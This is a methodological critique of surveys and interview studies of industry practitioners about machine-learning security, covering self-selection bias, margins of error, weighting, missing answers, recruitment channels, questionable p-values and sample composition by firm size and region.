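Bradley and colleagues checked three further online surveys of small to medium size, and two also missed the CDC's figure, so small surveys are not automatically better. Axios–Ipsos did well because its organisers recruited more carefully, for instance by giving tablets and internet access to panel members who had no internet at home.

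A survey of 139 or 271 practitioners has wide confidence intervals, so it is less likely than Delphi–Facebook to convey false precision, but its bias can be just as large. Delphi–Facebook also asked about vaccination, and most people know whether they have been vaccinated. Questions about a model's security leave more room for mistaken answers, which would come on top of any selection bias.

### People who declined, and people who did not reply

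Most online surveys have no record of the people who decide not to take part. Grosse and colleagues recorded a few of them in their earlier survey. They had approached many of their 139 respondents by direct message, and nine other people replied that they had looked at the questionnaire but did not want to fill it in because they felt they knew too little, had never come across the topic, or did not consider it relevant to their area. One more person refused for confidentiality reasons, and five submitted empty forms.

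The nine who did not answer are direct evidence that people with less knowledge of ML security were choosing not to respond, but they are too few to matter by themselves. Forty of the 139 respondents, or 29 per cent, reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning. If the nine had answered and none had such knowledge, the share would have been 27 per cent.

People who ignored the message could bias the results far more. Grosse and colleagues do not report how many people they contacted, so readers cannot calculate the response rate. If practitioners who knew about adversarial machine learning were three times as likely to answer as the rest, the true share with that knowledge would be 12 per cent.

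Self-selection distorts some results more than others. Respondents with AML knowledge reported that their organisations used an average of 3.45 of seven listed security measures, such as documentation, security testing or an incident plan, compared with 2.72 for other respondents. The average for the whole sample is about 2.9. If only 12 per cent of practitioners have AML knowledge, and respondents are otherwise typical of people with the same knowledge, the population average would be about 2.8. The bias is small because AML knowledge is only loosely related to the number of measures. It could be much larger if people were also more likely to respond to the survey when their organisation had more measures.

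Neither survey paid its participants. Grosse and colleagues wanted to avoid people who took part only for the money, a reasonable concern when anyone can fill in an anonymous form at random. But without payment, interest in the subject becomes one of the main reasons to answer. Grosse and colleagues write that many participants in the survey of 271 were eager to contribute because the topic interested them.

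They also had a reason to expect less self-selection the second time. Most of the new questionnaire asked for ordinary facts about an AI project, such as where the training data came from and who could query the model. Practitioners could answer these questions without any background in security, and nobody complained that they were unfamiliar. This probably made the survey more accessible to people like the nine who had declined before. But people who consider such facts confidential still had a reason to decline, and they may well work at the firms that restrict access most.

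### The 6 per cent margin of error

Grosse and colleagues give the survey of 271 a margin of error of around 6 per cent, at a confidence level of 95 per cent and for a population of more than 50,000. They do not show the calculation, but the standard formula for a simple random sample reproduces the figure:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 271) = 0.0595, or about 6 percentage points

The 0.5 is the proportion in an evenly split population, which gives the widest margin. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, 95 per cent of which lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The size of the population hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample. By the same formula, a margin of 2 points would require about 2,400 people, in line with the "several thousand" that Grosse and colleagues mention.

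Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be 6 points only for questions that all 271 people answered. It would be 6.9 points for the 201 who completed the questionnaire and 16 points for the 37 or so who worked in cybersecurity.

The margin-of-error formula describes how much results would vary across many random samples from the same population. Grosse and colleagues instead recruited participants through social media and personal contacts. The 6-point margin is therefore the error a survey with a random sample would have had, and it doesn't include the error from self-selection.

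The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for survey researchers, has long warned against this use of the formula. Research Live's *AAPOR sounds note of caution over non-probability online panels* reports that an AAPOR task force found "no generally accepted theoretical basis" for projecting results from such panels to the general population. In a talk at AAPOR's conference, Langer (2026) quoted the association's statement that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is "misleading". AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) also restricts the margin of sampling error to probability samples.

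However, AAPOR changed its code of ethics in 2015 to allow measures of precision for opt-in surveys if researchers describe the underlying model and its assumptions in detail. Its guidance (AAPOR, 2016) includes the simple margin-of-error formula among the acceptable methods. Researchers who use the formula should state that the margin assumes approximately unbiased estimates, explain why they believe this, and say whether anyone has checked. Researchers may also choose not to report a margin. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) likewise explains that the mathematics of random sampling justifies the margin in a probability survey, while in an opt-in survey the margin has to rest on modelling assumptions.

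Grosse and colleagues meet part of this standard. They acknowledge that their sample leans towards Europe and includes only English speakers, and they support their margin by noting that their respondents' demographics match those of the wider population. They do not say that the margin depends on the estimates being unbiased. They also argue that a 6-point margin is acceptable because they wanted to find conceptual mismatches between academic attacks and industrial practice. They hardly need a margin for that purpose. If some firms allow only a handful of queries, attacks that require thousands will fail against those firms, whatever their share of the industry. But they also conclude that researchers assume access which is "not frequently available" in practice, and that conclusion does depend on how common such access is.

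### The Kaggle benchmark

Grosse and colleagues take their comparison population mainly from a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. Its more than 25,000 respondents also chose whether to take part, so it shares the basic weakness of the surveys it is supposed to validate. A large sample does not remove this weakness, as the vaccine surveys show. If practitioners who answer online surveys are younger or better educated than those who don't, all of these samples could resemble each other and still differ from practitioners at large.

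The comparison is also fairly loose. For the survey of 139, Grosse and colleagues redrew Kaggle's charts next to their own and judged by eye that the two roughly matched. The charts use different units, and the figures on how long firms had used ML come from Kaggle's 2020 report because the 2021 report doesn't include them. For the survey of 271, Grosse and colleagues added their own earlier survey as a second benchmark, although they had recruited for both surveys in similar ways.

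The researchers produced part of the agreement themselves. When too few women had answered the earlier survey, they approached communities for women in the field, and they monitored the gender ratio in the later one. This is sensible, but a match that researchers aimed for is not independent evidence that the sample is representative. The survey of 271 differed from Kaggle's on two characteristics. Its respondents' team sizes were different, and their years of experience were closer to those of Kaggle's American respondents than its worldwide ones, which Grosse and colleagues take as a sign of a possible bias towards Western countries.

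Respondents can match the population perfectly on age, gender and degree and still differ from it in how often they secure their models. Suppose that half of all practitioners have a master's degree, and that 10 per cent of each half secure their models. If those who secure their models are three times as likely to answer the survey, half of the respondents will have a master's degree, as in the population, but 25 per cent of respondents will secure their models.

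Bradley and colleagues suggest that researchers who cannot show that a sample is representative could, for example, offer evidence that the answers they care about are independent of whatever made people take part. The survey of 271 contains some evidence of this kind. Grosse and colleagues found no statistically significant correlations between respondents' experience with AI security and the access outsiders had to their models and data. Over-representing people with such experience would not bias the figures on access if their firms grant the same access as other firms.

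This defends the survey better than the comparison with Kaggle does, though it has limits. Grosse and colleagues ran 56 tests and set a strict threshold to avoid false positives. The weakest correlation they report as significant had an absolute value of 0.23, so they could easily have missed a weaker one. The result also concerns only selection by experience, so it does not rule out that firms with strict access rules kept their employees from answering.

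### What weighting can and cannot repair

Survey researchers often try to correct an unbalanced sample by weighting some answers more heavily. Suppose that half of all practitioners work at large firms, where 30 per cent secure their models, and half at small firms, where 10 per cent do. The true share is 20 per cent. If 80 per cent of respondents come from large firms but the sample is otherwise typical, the survey shows 26 per cent. The researcher can correct this to 20 per cent by multiplying each answer from a large firm by 0.5/0.8 and each answer from a small firm by 0.5/0.2.

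Now suppose that, at firms of either size, practitioners who secure their models are also three times as likely to answer as those who do not. The survey would show 56 per cent at large firms and 25 per cent at small ones. If 80 per cent of respondents again come from large firms, the unweighted result is 50 per cent, and weighting by firm size lowers it only to 41 per cent, about twice the true figure. Weighting corrects for differences in response rates between the groups it uses, but it works only if the people who answered in each group resemble those who did not.

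The vaccine surveys show how much this assumption can matter. Census Household Pulse weighted its answers by education, age, sex, race and state, but its estimate was still 14 points too high. Delphi–Facebook left out education and race. To test whether this explained its error, Bradley and colleagues took one wave of Axios–Ipsos data from March 2021 and weighted it only by age and gender, to roughly imitate Delphi–Facebook's method. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Delphi–Facebook in the same period. Most of the difference therefore came from who entered the surveys.

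More elaborate methods estimate each person's chance of taking part and weight their answers by its inverse. A brief from OPRE (2024), a research office of the US government, calls the true chances "unknown (and unknowable)" in opt-in samples and notes that the methods need strong assumptions to remove selection bias. Dutwin (2025), who runs a panel that competes with opt-in surveys, writes that national estimates from opt-in surveys are often close to benchmarks, although results for particular groups are less stable. But the organisers of a general opinion survey can use a census for their weights and check some of their results against official records, while researchers in ML security have no census or official records to use in these ways.

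Weighting also makes estimates less precise. AAPOR's guidance is to multiply the margin of error by √(1 + *c*²), where *c* is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the example with large and small firms, this factor is 1.25, so a margin of 6 points would grow to 7.5.

Grosse and colleagues report unweighted percentages. Weighting them with Kaggle's data would have changed little, because the two samples are so similar, and could have introduced Kaggle's own biases. Interest in security would be the most useful characteristic to weight by, but nobody knows how it is distributed among practitioners.

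### Missing answers

Respondents also self-select when they choose which questions to answer. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 70 of the 271 respondents left part of the questionnaire blank. The researchers kept them in the data and reported how many answers were missing for each question, so readers can calculate how much the gaps could affect the results.

One question asked how many queries a third party could make to the respondent's model. Of the respondents, 36.5 per cent said they allowed none and 19.1 per cent gave no answer. If those who answered did so correctly, the true share of the sample that allowed no queries is between 36.5 per cent (if everyone who skipped the question allowed queries) and 55.6 per cent (if none of them did). Leaving out the missing answers gives 45 per cent, but this assumes that the people who skipped the question are like those who answered it. They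 may differ, for example because they are unsure about the model's interface or not allowed to discuss it.

These bounds describe only the 271 people, so they include no sampling error. If the 271 were a random sample, adding the usual margin of error at each end would give a range for the population of about 31 to 62 per cent. That is well over twice as wide as the 12-point range implied by a margin of 6 points.

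Missing answers matter most for rare properties. In the survey, 6.6 per cent of respondents said that third parties could access their training data, and 71.6 per cent said that third parties could not. The remaining 21.8 per cent gave neither answer, so the share with accessible training data could be as high as 28.4 per cent, more than four times the reported figure.

Missing answers also affect one of the main conclusions. Grosse and colleagues write that an evasion attack needing fewer than 100 queries could target between 28.8 and 44.4 per cent of the models in their sample. The higher figure covers every respondent who reported allowing queries, with missing answers counted as models that nobody can attack. If all the models with missing answers accept queries, the figure rises to 63.5 per cent.

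The "no queries" category is itself uncertain, because the lowest option in the printed questionnaire is "<10" rather than zero. The 36.5 per cent may therefore be people who allowed fewer than ten queries, including some who allowed a few. Elsewhere in the results, 48.1 per cent of respondents said that outsiders could not query their model at all, which is within the bounds but well above 36.5 per cent.

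The same calculation works for people who never opened the questionnaire, but it gives a much wider range. Suppose that one in ten people invited to a survey responds, and half of the respondents say that they secure their models. The share among everyone invited could then be anything from 5 to 95 per cent. *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* proposes that pollsters report a "total margin of error", which includes both the sampling error and the largest error that nonresponse could cause. Readers cannot calculate this maximum error for the two practitioner surveys, because Grosse and colleagues do not say how many people received an invitation.

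## Does it matter where participants are recruited?

People can only answer a survey if they see the invitation, so the recruitment channel strongly influences how many security specialists, academics or freelancers end up in a sample. The channel matters most for results about knowledge and concern, because groups of practitioners differ in both. It probably matters less for facts about a system, such as whether outsiders can query a model.

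### The channels in use

Researchers have rarely recruited for practitioner studies at security conferences, although these are an obvious place to find people who know about attacks on ML. Of the six studies that describe their recruitment, only the one by Kakkad and colleagues recruited at a conference. It had 12 respondents, so people recruited at a conference make up at most about 2 per cent of the 541 participants in the six studies. The two surveys by Grosse and colleagues, which relied on personal contacts, social media and Slack, account for 410 of the 541.

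Recruiting at a security conference reaches people who work in security or want to, but misses most data scientists, who have little reason to attend. This probably makes practitioners look more knowledgeable and more worried than they are. Kakkad and colleagues also recruited through an alumni message board, which reaches only Carnegie Mellon graduates and so probably raises the level of formal training in the sample. That may not affect answers about security much, since Boenisch and colleagues found no significant relation between practitioners' level of education and their awareness of attacks and defences.

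Researchers who study attacks on ML can easily recruit people they know, but those people are likely to have heard of such attacks. Bieringer and colleagues took only one or two people from their own networks. They found most of the others through start-up databases, and some participants passed the request on to colleagues. They pitched the study directly to decision-makers and, unsurprisingly, eight of the 15 interviewees were managers. Nine of the 14 who completed the background questionnaire had a PhD, and six had attended lectures or seminars on security, although the study required no security knowledge. A manager can probably explain a firm's priorities well, but may know less about how an engineer has configured a particular model.

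Researchers can recruit on LinkedIn with public posts, which depend on readers being interested enough to click, or with direct messages to people chosen by job title. In their survey of 139 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues found that direct messages brought in more respondents than general posts, even when the recipients were strangers. Both methods miss people without a profile, and direct messages also tend to miss those whose job title doesn't mention ML, such as an accountant who maintains one forecasting model. These people probably know less about AML than the average ML engineer, so leaving them out makes practitioners as a whole look better informed than they are.

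Boenisch and colleagues recruited mainly through posts, and 1,471 people clicked on their link. Only 94, or 6 per cent, completed the questionnaire, including 11 students whom the researchers later removed. The introduction said that the survey was about awareness of security and privacy, which gave people uninterested in the subject a reason to leave. The researchers accepted the risk of attracting too many people who were already interested. Even so, 24 per cent of the respondents had never heard of any of the four attacks in the questionnaire. If the sample does lean towards interested people, the share of all practitioners who have never heard of any of these attacks is probably higher.

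For comparison, 32 of the 40 students in a university ML course completed the pilot version of the same survey. Self-selection can skew the sample much less when a researcher can hand a questionnaire to a whole class. An employer could do the same with a whole department, although staff might worry about who would read their answers.

The effect of recruiting on Slack depends on the community. For the survey of 139, Grosse and colleagues approached members of groups for data analysts and software developers, and users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing models against attacks. Almost anyone who uses the toolbox would know about AML. If ten of the 40 respondents who reported such knowledge came from that group, the share among the remaining respondents would be 23 per cent, compared with 29 per cent overall. For their later survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse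 and colleagues recruited in communities for running ML systems (MLOps), for ML security (MLSecOps) and for women who program in Python (PyLadies). Members of the MLOps and PyLadies communities should be much closer to ordinary practitioners than members of the MLSecOps community, but recruiting in any of them misses people who do not join professional communities.

In the earlier survey, Grosse and colleagues used different links to track recruitment. They found from the links that 35 of the 139 respondents were academics without industry experience, and they warn that they may therefore have underestimated how often attacks occur in practice. Researchers could also use such links to compare answers across recruitment channels, which would show fairly directly how much the choice of channel matters.

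### Six tests on twelve people

Twenty-four people emailed Kakkad and colleagues in response to the posters at the Women in Cybersecurity conference and the notice on the alumni board. The researchers selected 12 adults who worked in ML or security and paid each $5 for a ten-minute survey. They conclude from the survey that an "expertise effect" exists, in which people with a background in security are more concerned about attacks on ML, but a background in ML makes no difference.

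The evidence comes from six Fisher's exact tests, which check whether two properties are related in a small sample. Each test compares one kind of background with the answers to one question. Kakkad and colleagues treat a p-value below 0.05 as a sign of a relation, and three of the six tests meet this standard: those for work experience in security, education in security and education in privacy. Work experience in privacy does not, according to both the paper's text and its table.

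Six independent tests have about a one in four chance (1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26) of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/6 = 0.0083. Only the result for education in privacy, with a p-value of 0.001, falls below this threshold. The two security results do not, so the evidence for the claimed expertise effect is already weak.

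A more basic problem is that the reported values are not p-values. For example, seven of the 12 respondents had education in security. Four of the 12 called security "extremely relevant" to ML, seven called it moderately relevant, and one chose a weaker option. Of the 792 ways to choose which seven respondents had the education, 28 produce the split that Kakkad and colleagues observed. This gives 28/792 = 0.035, the value in the paper. But a p-value also has to include every other split that is no more likely than the observed one. Adding these gives 57/792 = 0.072, which is above 0.05.

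The counts in the paper's appendix allow the same calculation for all six tests:

| Background | Value in the paper | Probability of the observed split alone | Full p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience in security | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.80 |
| Work experience in ML | 0.101 | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Work experience in privacy | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.43 |
| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in ML | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.07 |
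| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.177 | 0.73 |

None of the full p-values is below 0.05, even without the Bonferroni correction. The one result that seemed to survive the correction, for education in privacy, is an arithmetic mistake, since the formula in the appendix comes to 0.177, not 0.001. A seventh test in the appendix compares security experience with answers about how security measures affect a model. Its value in the paper is 0.007, but the full p-value is 0.21.

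Only one of the seven people with a security education called security extremely relevant to ML, compared with three of the five without one. With so few people, this is no evidence that a security education lowers concern, but it hardly supports Kakkad and colleagues' claim that education raises it.

It is also unclear which question the respondents were answering. The paper names question 13, which asks whether ML is essential in today's computer ecosystem, but the answer options in the appendix belong to question 10, on how relevant security is to ML. Neither question asks how worried respondents are about attacks. A security engineer could consider security highly relevant to ML and still not worry much about attacks because their employer handles security well.

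The survey is more useful for its individual accounts. Five of the 12 said they had come across security vulnerabilities in ML projects, and one wrote that attackers could easily evade a defensive system's feature extraction. Some other problems respondents named, such as the reverse engineering of embedded devices, are not specific to ML.

### Testing for an effect of security background

A survey at a security conference would be a poor way to find out whether a security background makes people more concerned, even with correct p-values and many more respondents. A researcher needs people with and without such a background, and nearly everyone at the conference has one. Only three of the 12 people in the survey had no work experience in security.

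The few people without a security background are also unusual. Suppose that 60 per cent of practitioners with a security background are concerned about attacks on ML, and 30 per cent of those without. The first group attends the conference for work, whether or not ML attacks concern them. In the second group, those who are concerned are three times as likely to attend and answer as those who are not. By the response-odds formula, 56 per cent of the respondents without a security background will be concerned, so the survey will show a gap of 4 percentage points instead of the true 30. The survey could also exaggerate the gap, if a poster about ML security mostly attracts the security professionals who already worry about it.

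The second study in the same paper has a similar but more extreme problem. Kakkad and colleagues recruited 15 students who were enthusiastic about security or about capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden codes. They tested whether students who had used such contests before were more likely to prefer learning through them. Fourteen of the 15 had used them, which left only one person in the comparison group. With groups of that size, Fisher's test cannot give a p-value below 1/15, or 0.067, so it could not have found a relation at the 0.05 level. Its failure to find one is therefore not evidence about whether a relation exists.

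### Which groups worry more

The survey of 139 practitioners provides better evidence that answers differ by background. Grosse and colleagues described five attacks and asked respondents to rate each on a four-step scale from "irrelevant" to "very relevant". The 15 respondents who worked for IT security companies rated backdoors (p = 0.002), evasion (p = 0.02) and membership inference (p = 0.026) as more relevant than the others did. The ratings did not differ significantly for model stealing or for poisoning without a backdoor trigger. A Bonferroni correction for the five attacks would lower the threshold to 0.01, and only the result for backdoors would remain significant.

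Respondents with knowledge of AML were also more concerned about the attacks than other respondents. As a check, Grosse and colleagues had included a made-up attack in which altered training data deletes a model that does not exist yet. Respondents with AML knowledge did not rate this attack significantly higher than the others did, which suggests that they were not just giving high ratings to anything that sounded threatening.

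A recruitment channel that supplies too many knowledgeable people will raise the average level of concern, regardless of whether knowledge causes concern or the reverse. The average shifts by the change in that group's share of the sample multiplied by the difference in concern between the groups. If 60 per cent of security specialists and 30 per cent of other practitioners consider an attack very relevant, a sample with 10 per cent specialists will give an overall figure of 33 per cent, and one with 50 per cent specialists will give 45 per cent.

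Where participants were recruited matters most for the 2020 study. Ten of the 28 organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed (36 per cent) were in cybersecurity, compared with 11 per cent of respondents in the survey of 139 and 14 per cent in the survey of 271. If security companies see AML as a bigger threat than others do, the 2020 interviews probably overstated how seriously organisations in general took it.

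A recruitment channel can also bias results in opposite directions. In the survey of 139 people, women rated model stealing as less relevant than men did (p = 0.021). The Women in Cybersecurity conference supplies more women and more security specialists than a random sample of practitioners would. The additional women may lower the relevance ratings for model stealing while the additional specialists raise them, partly cancelling out the bias. Twelve respondents are too few to correct for this reliably.

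Other differences in background seem to matter less. Grosse and colleagues found no significant difference in concern between technical and non-technical staff. The 18 respondents in healthcare did not rate membership inference higher than others did (p = 0.7), though many of them presumably work with patient data. The researchers acknowledge that with groups this small, the tests could have missed moderate differences.

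The recruitment channel can also affect answers about facts. In the survey of 271 practitioners, access to models was not significantly related to knowledge of AI security. But practitioners who knew more about AI in general, and those at companies with more mature AI projects, reported using less data from public sources (correlations between −0.23 and −0.34). Attackers can use public data to poison a model without breaking into the company. If Slack communities for ML engineers attract especially experienced people, a survey that recruits there will understate how many models are exposed to poisoning.

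### Recruiting without mentioning security

Mink and colleagues tried to avoid attracting people interested in security. They posted their study as a paid job on Upwork, offered 89 dollars for 90 minutes, and did not mention security or privacy in the advertisement. Applicants needed at least one year of experience at a company developing predictive models or gathering data for them. The researchers checked this with two screening questions and could also read applicants' profiles and CVs, which helped them choose people from varied backgrounds. They invited 23 people and later removed two who turned out during the interview to lack the required experience.

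The researchers also delayed mentioning security in the interviews. They first asked about participants' education, learning habits and current projects, to see whether anyone would bring up security unprompted. They asked about general security third and AML last. Evidence from software development suggests that this order is sensible. Boenisch and colleagues describe work by Naiakshina and others in which computer science students used significantly more security measures when explicitly asked to. People who know that a study is about security may similarly describe their work as more security-conscious than it is.

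The approach reached people who were unlikely to answer a poster at a security conference. One engineer told the interviewers, "I consider computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields". A data scientist who summarised documents for clients had never heard of security problems in models themselves, as opposed to the data. Research into why firms leave models undefended needs to include such people.

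But paid recruitment also skews the sample toward practitioners who take on freelance work and consider 89 dollars worth an hour and a half of their time. It misses permanent employees who don't need extra work or whose contracts forbid it. The 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed were between 23 and 37 years old, 17 of them were men, and their median work experience was three years. Mink and colleagues attribute the age and gender skew to the makeup of freelancing platforms. Their sample also had fewer people with PhDs and many more with bachelor's degrees than the sample of Bieringer and colleagues.

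Recruiting freelancers probably leads a study to understate practitioners' knowledge of AML. Awareness rose with ML experience in Boenisch and colleagues' survey, so a sample in which half the people have three years' experience or less should be less aware than average. Freelancers may also see only part of a client's system and not know about defences others have put in place.

Comparing studies does not isolate the effect of the recruitment channel. Slightly more than half of the interviewees from Upwork knew about AML in some form. In the survey of 139, which recruited partly among users of an AML tool, only 29 per cent reported knowledge of it, and in 2020 only five of 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge. If the channel were the main influence, the Upwork sample should have had the lowest share. The results more likely differ because the studies used different thresholds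 for knowledge, since it takes much less to have heard of AML than to call oneself knowledgeable about it.

### Comparisons of developer samples

To separate the effect of the recruitment channel from the effect of the question, researchers have to ask people from several channels the same questions. Some work has done this with software developers in general. Kaur, Amft and colleagues (2022), in *Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies*, reviewed 59 papers to identify popular recruitment platforms, then gave 706 people from six of those platforms an online questionnaire about programming and security. Participants from all six platforms reported plenty of experience, skills and knowledge in both software development and security.

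Kaur and colleagues recommend Upwork for studies in which developers write code. For larger studies they suggest Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, with a screening survey. For security studies they recommend both platforms and Freelancer, another site for contract work. This gives some support to Mink and colleagues' choice of Upwork, although the two papers share several authors and so are not entirely independent.

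The comparison does not show that the platforms are interchangeable for research on ML security. It selected participants by their self-reported development experience, so it is less surprising that all the groups reported a lot of it. It also covered developers in general, and a platform with many good programmers can have few people who run ML in production.

Other work suggests that experience matters more than professional status. Boenisch and colleagues summarise an online study in which Acar and colleagues gave Python developers coding tasks and a questionnaire. Participants who described themselves as students and those who described themselves as professionals did not differ significantly in how secure their code was. Each additional year of experience was associated with a roughly 5 per cent higher likelihood of a secure solution and a 10 per cent higher likelihood of a working one.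 Salman and colleagues compared students and professionals on work that did not involve security, and found that those with equal experience of a topic wrote code of similar quality.

If the same holds for ML, researchers should pay more attention to how long participants have worked with models than to whether they are freelancers or employees. But writing a secure program in an experiment is different from describing an employer's defences. A student with five years of programming experience may write code as secure as a professional's but not know who monitors a bank's models.

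*A Meta-Research Agenda for Recruitment and Study Design for Developer Studies* (Smith, Danilova and Naiakshina, 2022) lists several questions that were still open even for ordinary software development, including whether computer science students can stand in for company developers, whether freelancing platforms can supply large samples, and how much researchers need to pay participants.

To test whether recruitment matters in ML security, a researcher could send the same questionnaire to an ML security community on Slack and to freelancers on Upwork, without mentioning security to either group. If 45 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other considered an attack very relevant, about 160 respondents from each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The total of about 320 is slightly more than the 271 people who answered Grosse and colleagues' later survey.

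## Which firms and countries are over-represented?

Practitioner studies of ML security draw most of their participants from North America and Europe. The firms they cover vary much more in size. Large technology firms dominate at most one of the four studies compared below, although a common complaint is that they dominate such research.

### Large technology firms

The complaint that studies over-represent large technology companies and universities comes from research on ML practitioners in general. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) cites 13 studies that recruited at such companies or universities, and only three that recruited elsewhere. Those studies cover subjects such as fairness and how people interpret a model's output, so the complaint may not apply to research on ML security.

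| Study | Unit counted | Smaller firms | Large firms | Location of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues, 2020 | 28 organisations | 10 small or medium-sized, no start-ups | 18 with over 1,000 employees | Mostly United States or Europe |
| Bieringer and colleagues, 2022 | 15 people | 9 at firms with under 50 employees, 6 at firms with under 200 | None | Europe |
| Grosse and colleagues, survey of 139 | People | 22% at firms with under 50 employees | 32.3% at firms with over 500 | 69% United States or Europe |
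| Grosse and colleagues, survey of 271 | People | 34% at firms with under 50 employees | 28.4% at firms with over 1,000 | 77.1% North America or Europe |

The complaint about large technology firms comes closest to the truth for the study by Siva Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft. But a large organisation is not necessarily a technology firm. Ten of the study's 28 organisations were in cybersecurity, most of the others were in healthcare, government, consulting or banking, and one was in food processing. The paper lists sizes and sectors separately, so it is unclear how many of the cybersecurity companies were large.

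Bieringer and colleagues' sample has the opposite bias, because they concentrated on smaller companies after two multinationals refused to take part. The two surveys by Grosse and colleagues cover the whole range of company sizes, and in the later one, more participants work at firms with under 50 employees than at firms with over 1,000.

All these studies can miss firms that do not think of themselves as ML users. Several companies declined to take part in Hopkins and Booth's study, saying they "don't do ML", and organisations that advertised ML on their websites gave the same answer. Firms that do not think they use ML are unlikely to defend their models, so omitting them probably makes industry look better protected than it is.

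Over-representing large firms biases a result only if large firms differ from small ones on the question asked. The evidence is mixed. Only six of the 28 organisations in the 2020 study were ready to assign staff to ML security, and all six were large organisations or government bodies. If the government bodies also had over 1,000 employees, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.06, which is weak evidence that readiness is related to size. In the survey of 271, company size was not significantly correlated with how much access outsiders had to models and data.

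The survey of 139 practitioners has the most direct test of whether company size matters. Grosse and colleagues modelled how many of seven listed security measures an organisation used. Company size had a coefficient of 0.01 (p = 0.87), compared with 0.15 (p = 0.004) for AI maturity, which is how far an organisation's ML projects have progressed. However, the model in effect compares firms of equal maturity. If large firms tend to be more mature, they may still use more measures on average, and a sample with too many large firms would then overstate how well firms protect themselves.

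The samples are also small in most sectors. In the survey of 271 respondents, 15.5 per cent worked in healthcare and 13.7 per cent in cybersecurity, but only 4.8 per cent, or 13 people, worked in finance and insurance. Even if those 13 were a random sample of practitioners in that sector, the margin of error would be about 27 percentage points.

### Firms and practitioners

Whether a sample contains too many people from large firms depends on whether it is supposed to represent firms or practitioners. Suppose an industry has 1,000 firms. Ten are large, secure their models and employ 198 practitioners each. The other 990 employ two practitioners each and secure nothing. Then 1 per cent of firms secure their models, but those firms employ 50 per cent of practitioners.

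A random survey of 100 practitioners will reach about 50 people at secure firms, while a random survey of 100 firms will find one secure firm on average and has a 35 per cent chance of finding none. The percentage of firms that are secure is the right figure for estimating how many companies need help. It is a poor guide to how many people depend on unprotected models, since a few large firms may serve most of the customers.

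A survey of practitioners can still estimate the share of firms that are secure if the researcher divides the weight of each answer by the number of practitioners at the respondent's firm. In the example, the 50 people from large firms count as 50/198, or 0.25 firms, and the 50 from small firms count as 50/2, or 25 firms. The share of secure firms is therefore 0.25/25.25, or 1 per cent.

Grosse and colleagues asked their 271 respondents for the number of employees at their organisation and the size of their team, which gives only a rough idea of how many practitioners each firm has. If firms with under 50 employees had three practitioners on average, firms with over 1,000 had 100, and those in between had 15, the survey would correspond to a population in which 80 per cent of firms are small and 2 per cent are large. The 28.4 per cent of respondents at large firms could then match the share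 of practitioners who work at such firms while being 14 times the share of firms that are large. Nobody knows how practitioners are spread across firms, although official business surveys could show how many firms of each size use AI.

### Several people from one organisation

*A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 people at five organisations about cyber threat intelligence, the information about attackers that organisations collect and share. The survey is not about ML security, but it illustrates a limitation of studies in which participants share an employer. Colleagues often use the same tools and follow the same rules, so 18 answers from five organisations contain less information than they would from 18 different ones.

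Survey researchers measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of participants per organisation, and *r* is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if colleagues' answers are no more alike than strangers' and 1 if colleagues always agree. The effective sample size is the number of participants divided by the design effect. Vasan et al. had an average of 3.6 participants per organisation. If *r* is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2.6 × 0.5 = 2.3, and the 18 participants give about as much information as eight from separate organisations.

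The value of 0.5 is an assumption. For a question of fact, such as which platform an organisation uses to share reports, *r* should be close to 1, giving an effective sample size of about five. For personal opinions, *r* may be closer to 0.1, giving an effective sample size of 14. Unequal groups reduce the effective sample size further, because *m* is then the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of participants. If ten of the 18 worked at one organisation and two at each of the others, *m* would be 6.4, and an *r* of 0.5 would give an effective sample size of about five.

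Vasan and colleagues argue that the difficulties their participants reported are not specific to one organisation, because people from five organisations named the same few. This must be true of the most common difficulty, the risk of exposing private information when sharing reports. Seventeen of the 18 participants named it, including everyone from at least four of the five organisations. But only seven had trouble translating reports into different formats, and all seven could work for the same organisation.

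Clustering is a smaller problem in the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues, where no more than three participants shared an employer. Siva Kumar and colleagues avoided the problem by counting each organisation once, even when they interviewed two people there. If the 271 respondents to the anonymous survey came in pairs from the same firms, an *r* of 0.5 would reduce the effective sample size to 181 and widen the margin of error for a random sample from 6 to 7.3 points.

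Researchers can make over-representation easier to judge by describing their sample by company as well as by person. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), an interview study of how companies use AI agents in software development, reports 16 participants from 12 companies, seven of which had more than 1,000 employees. Readers can therefore see that most of the companies were large and that few participants were colleagues.

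### North America and Europe

The raw percentages understate the geographic skew because they include respondents who did not say where their firm was based. In the survey of 139, 69 per cent of all respondents worked for organisations in the United States or Europe, but the share was 79 per cent among the 87 per cent who named a country. In the survey of 271, 77.1 per cent of all respondents worked at firms with headquarters in North America or Europe, compared with 82 per cent of those with a listed region.

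Only about seven of the 271 participants worked for firms headquartered in East Asia, six for African firms and one for a Latin American firm. Seven people are too few to show how Chinese, Japanese and South Korean companies protect their models. Grosse and colleagues also reached only practitioners who speak English, which excludes some people in Europe too.

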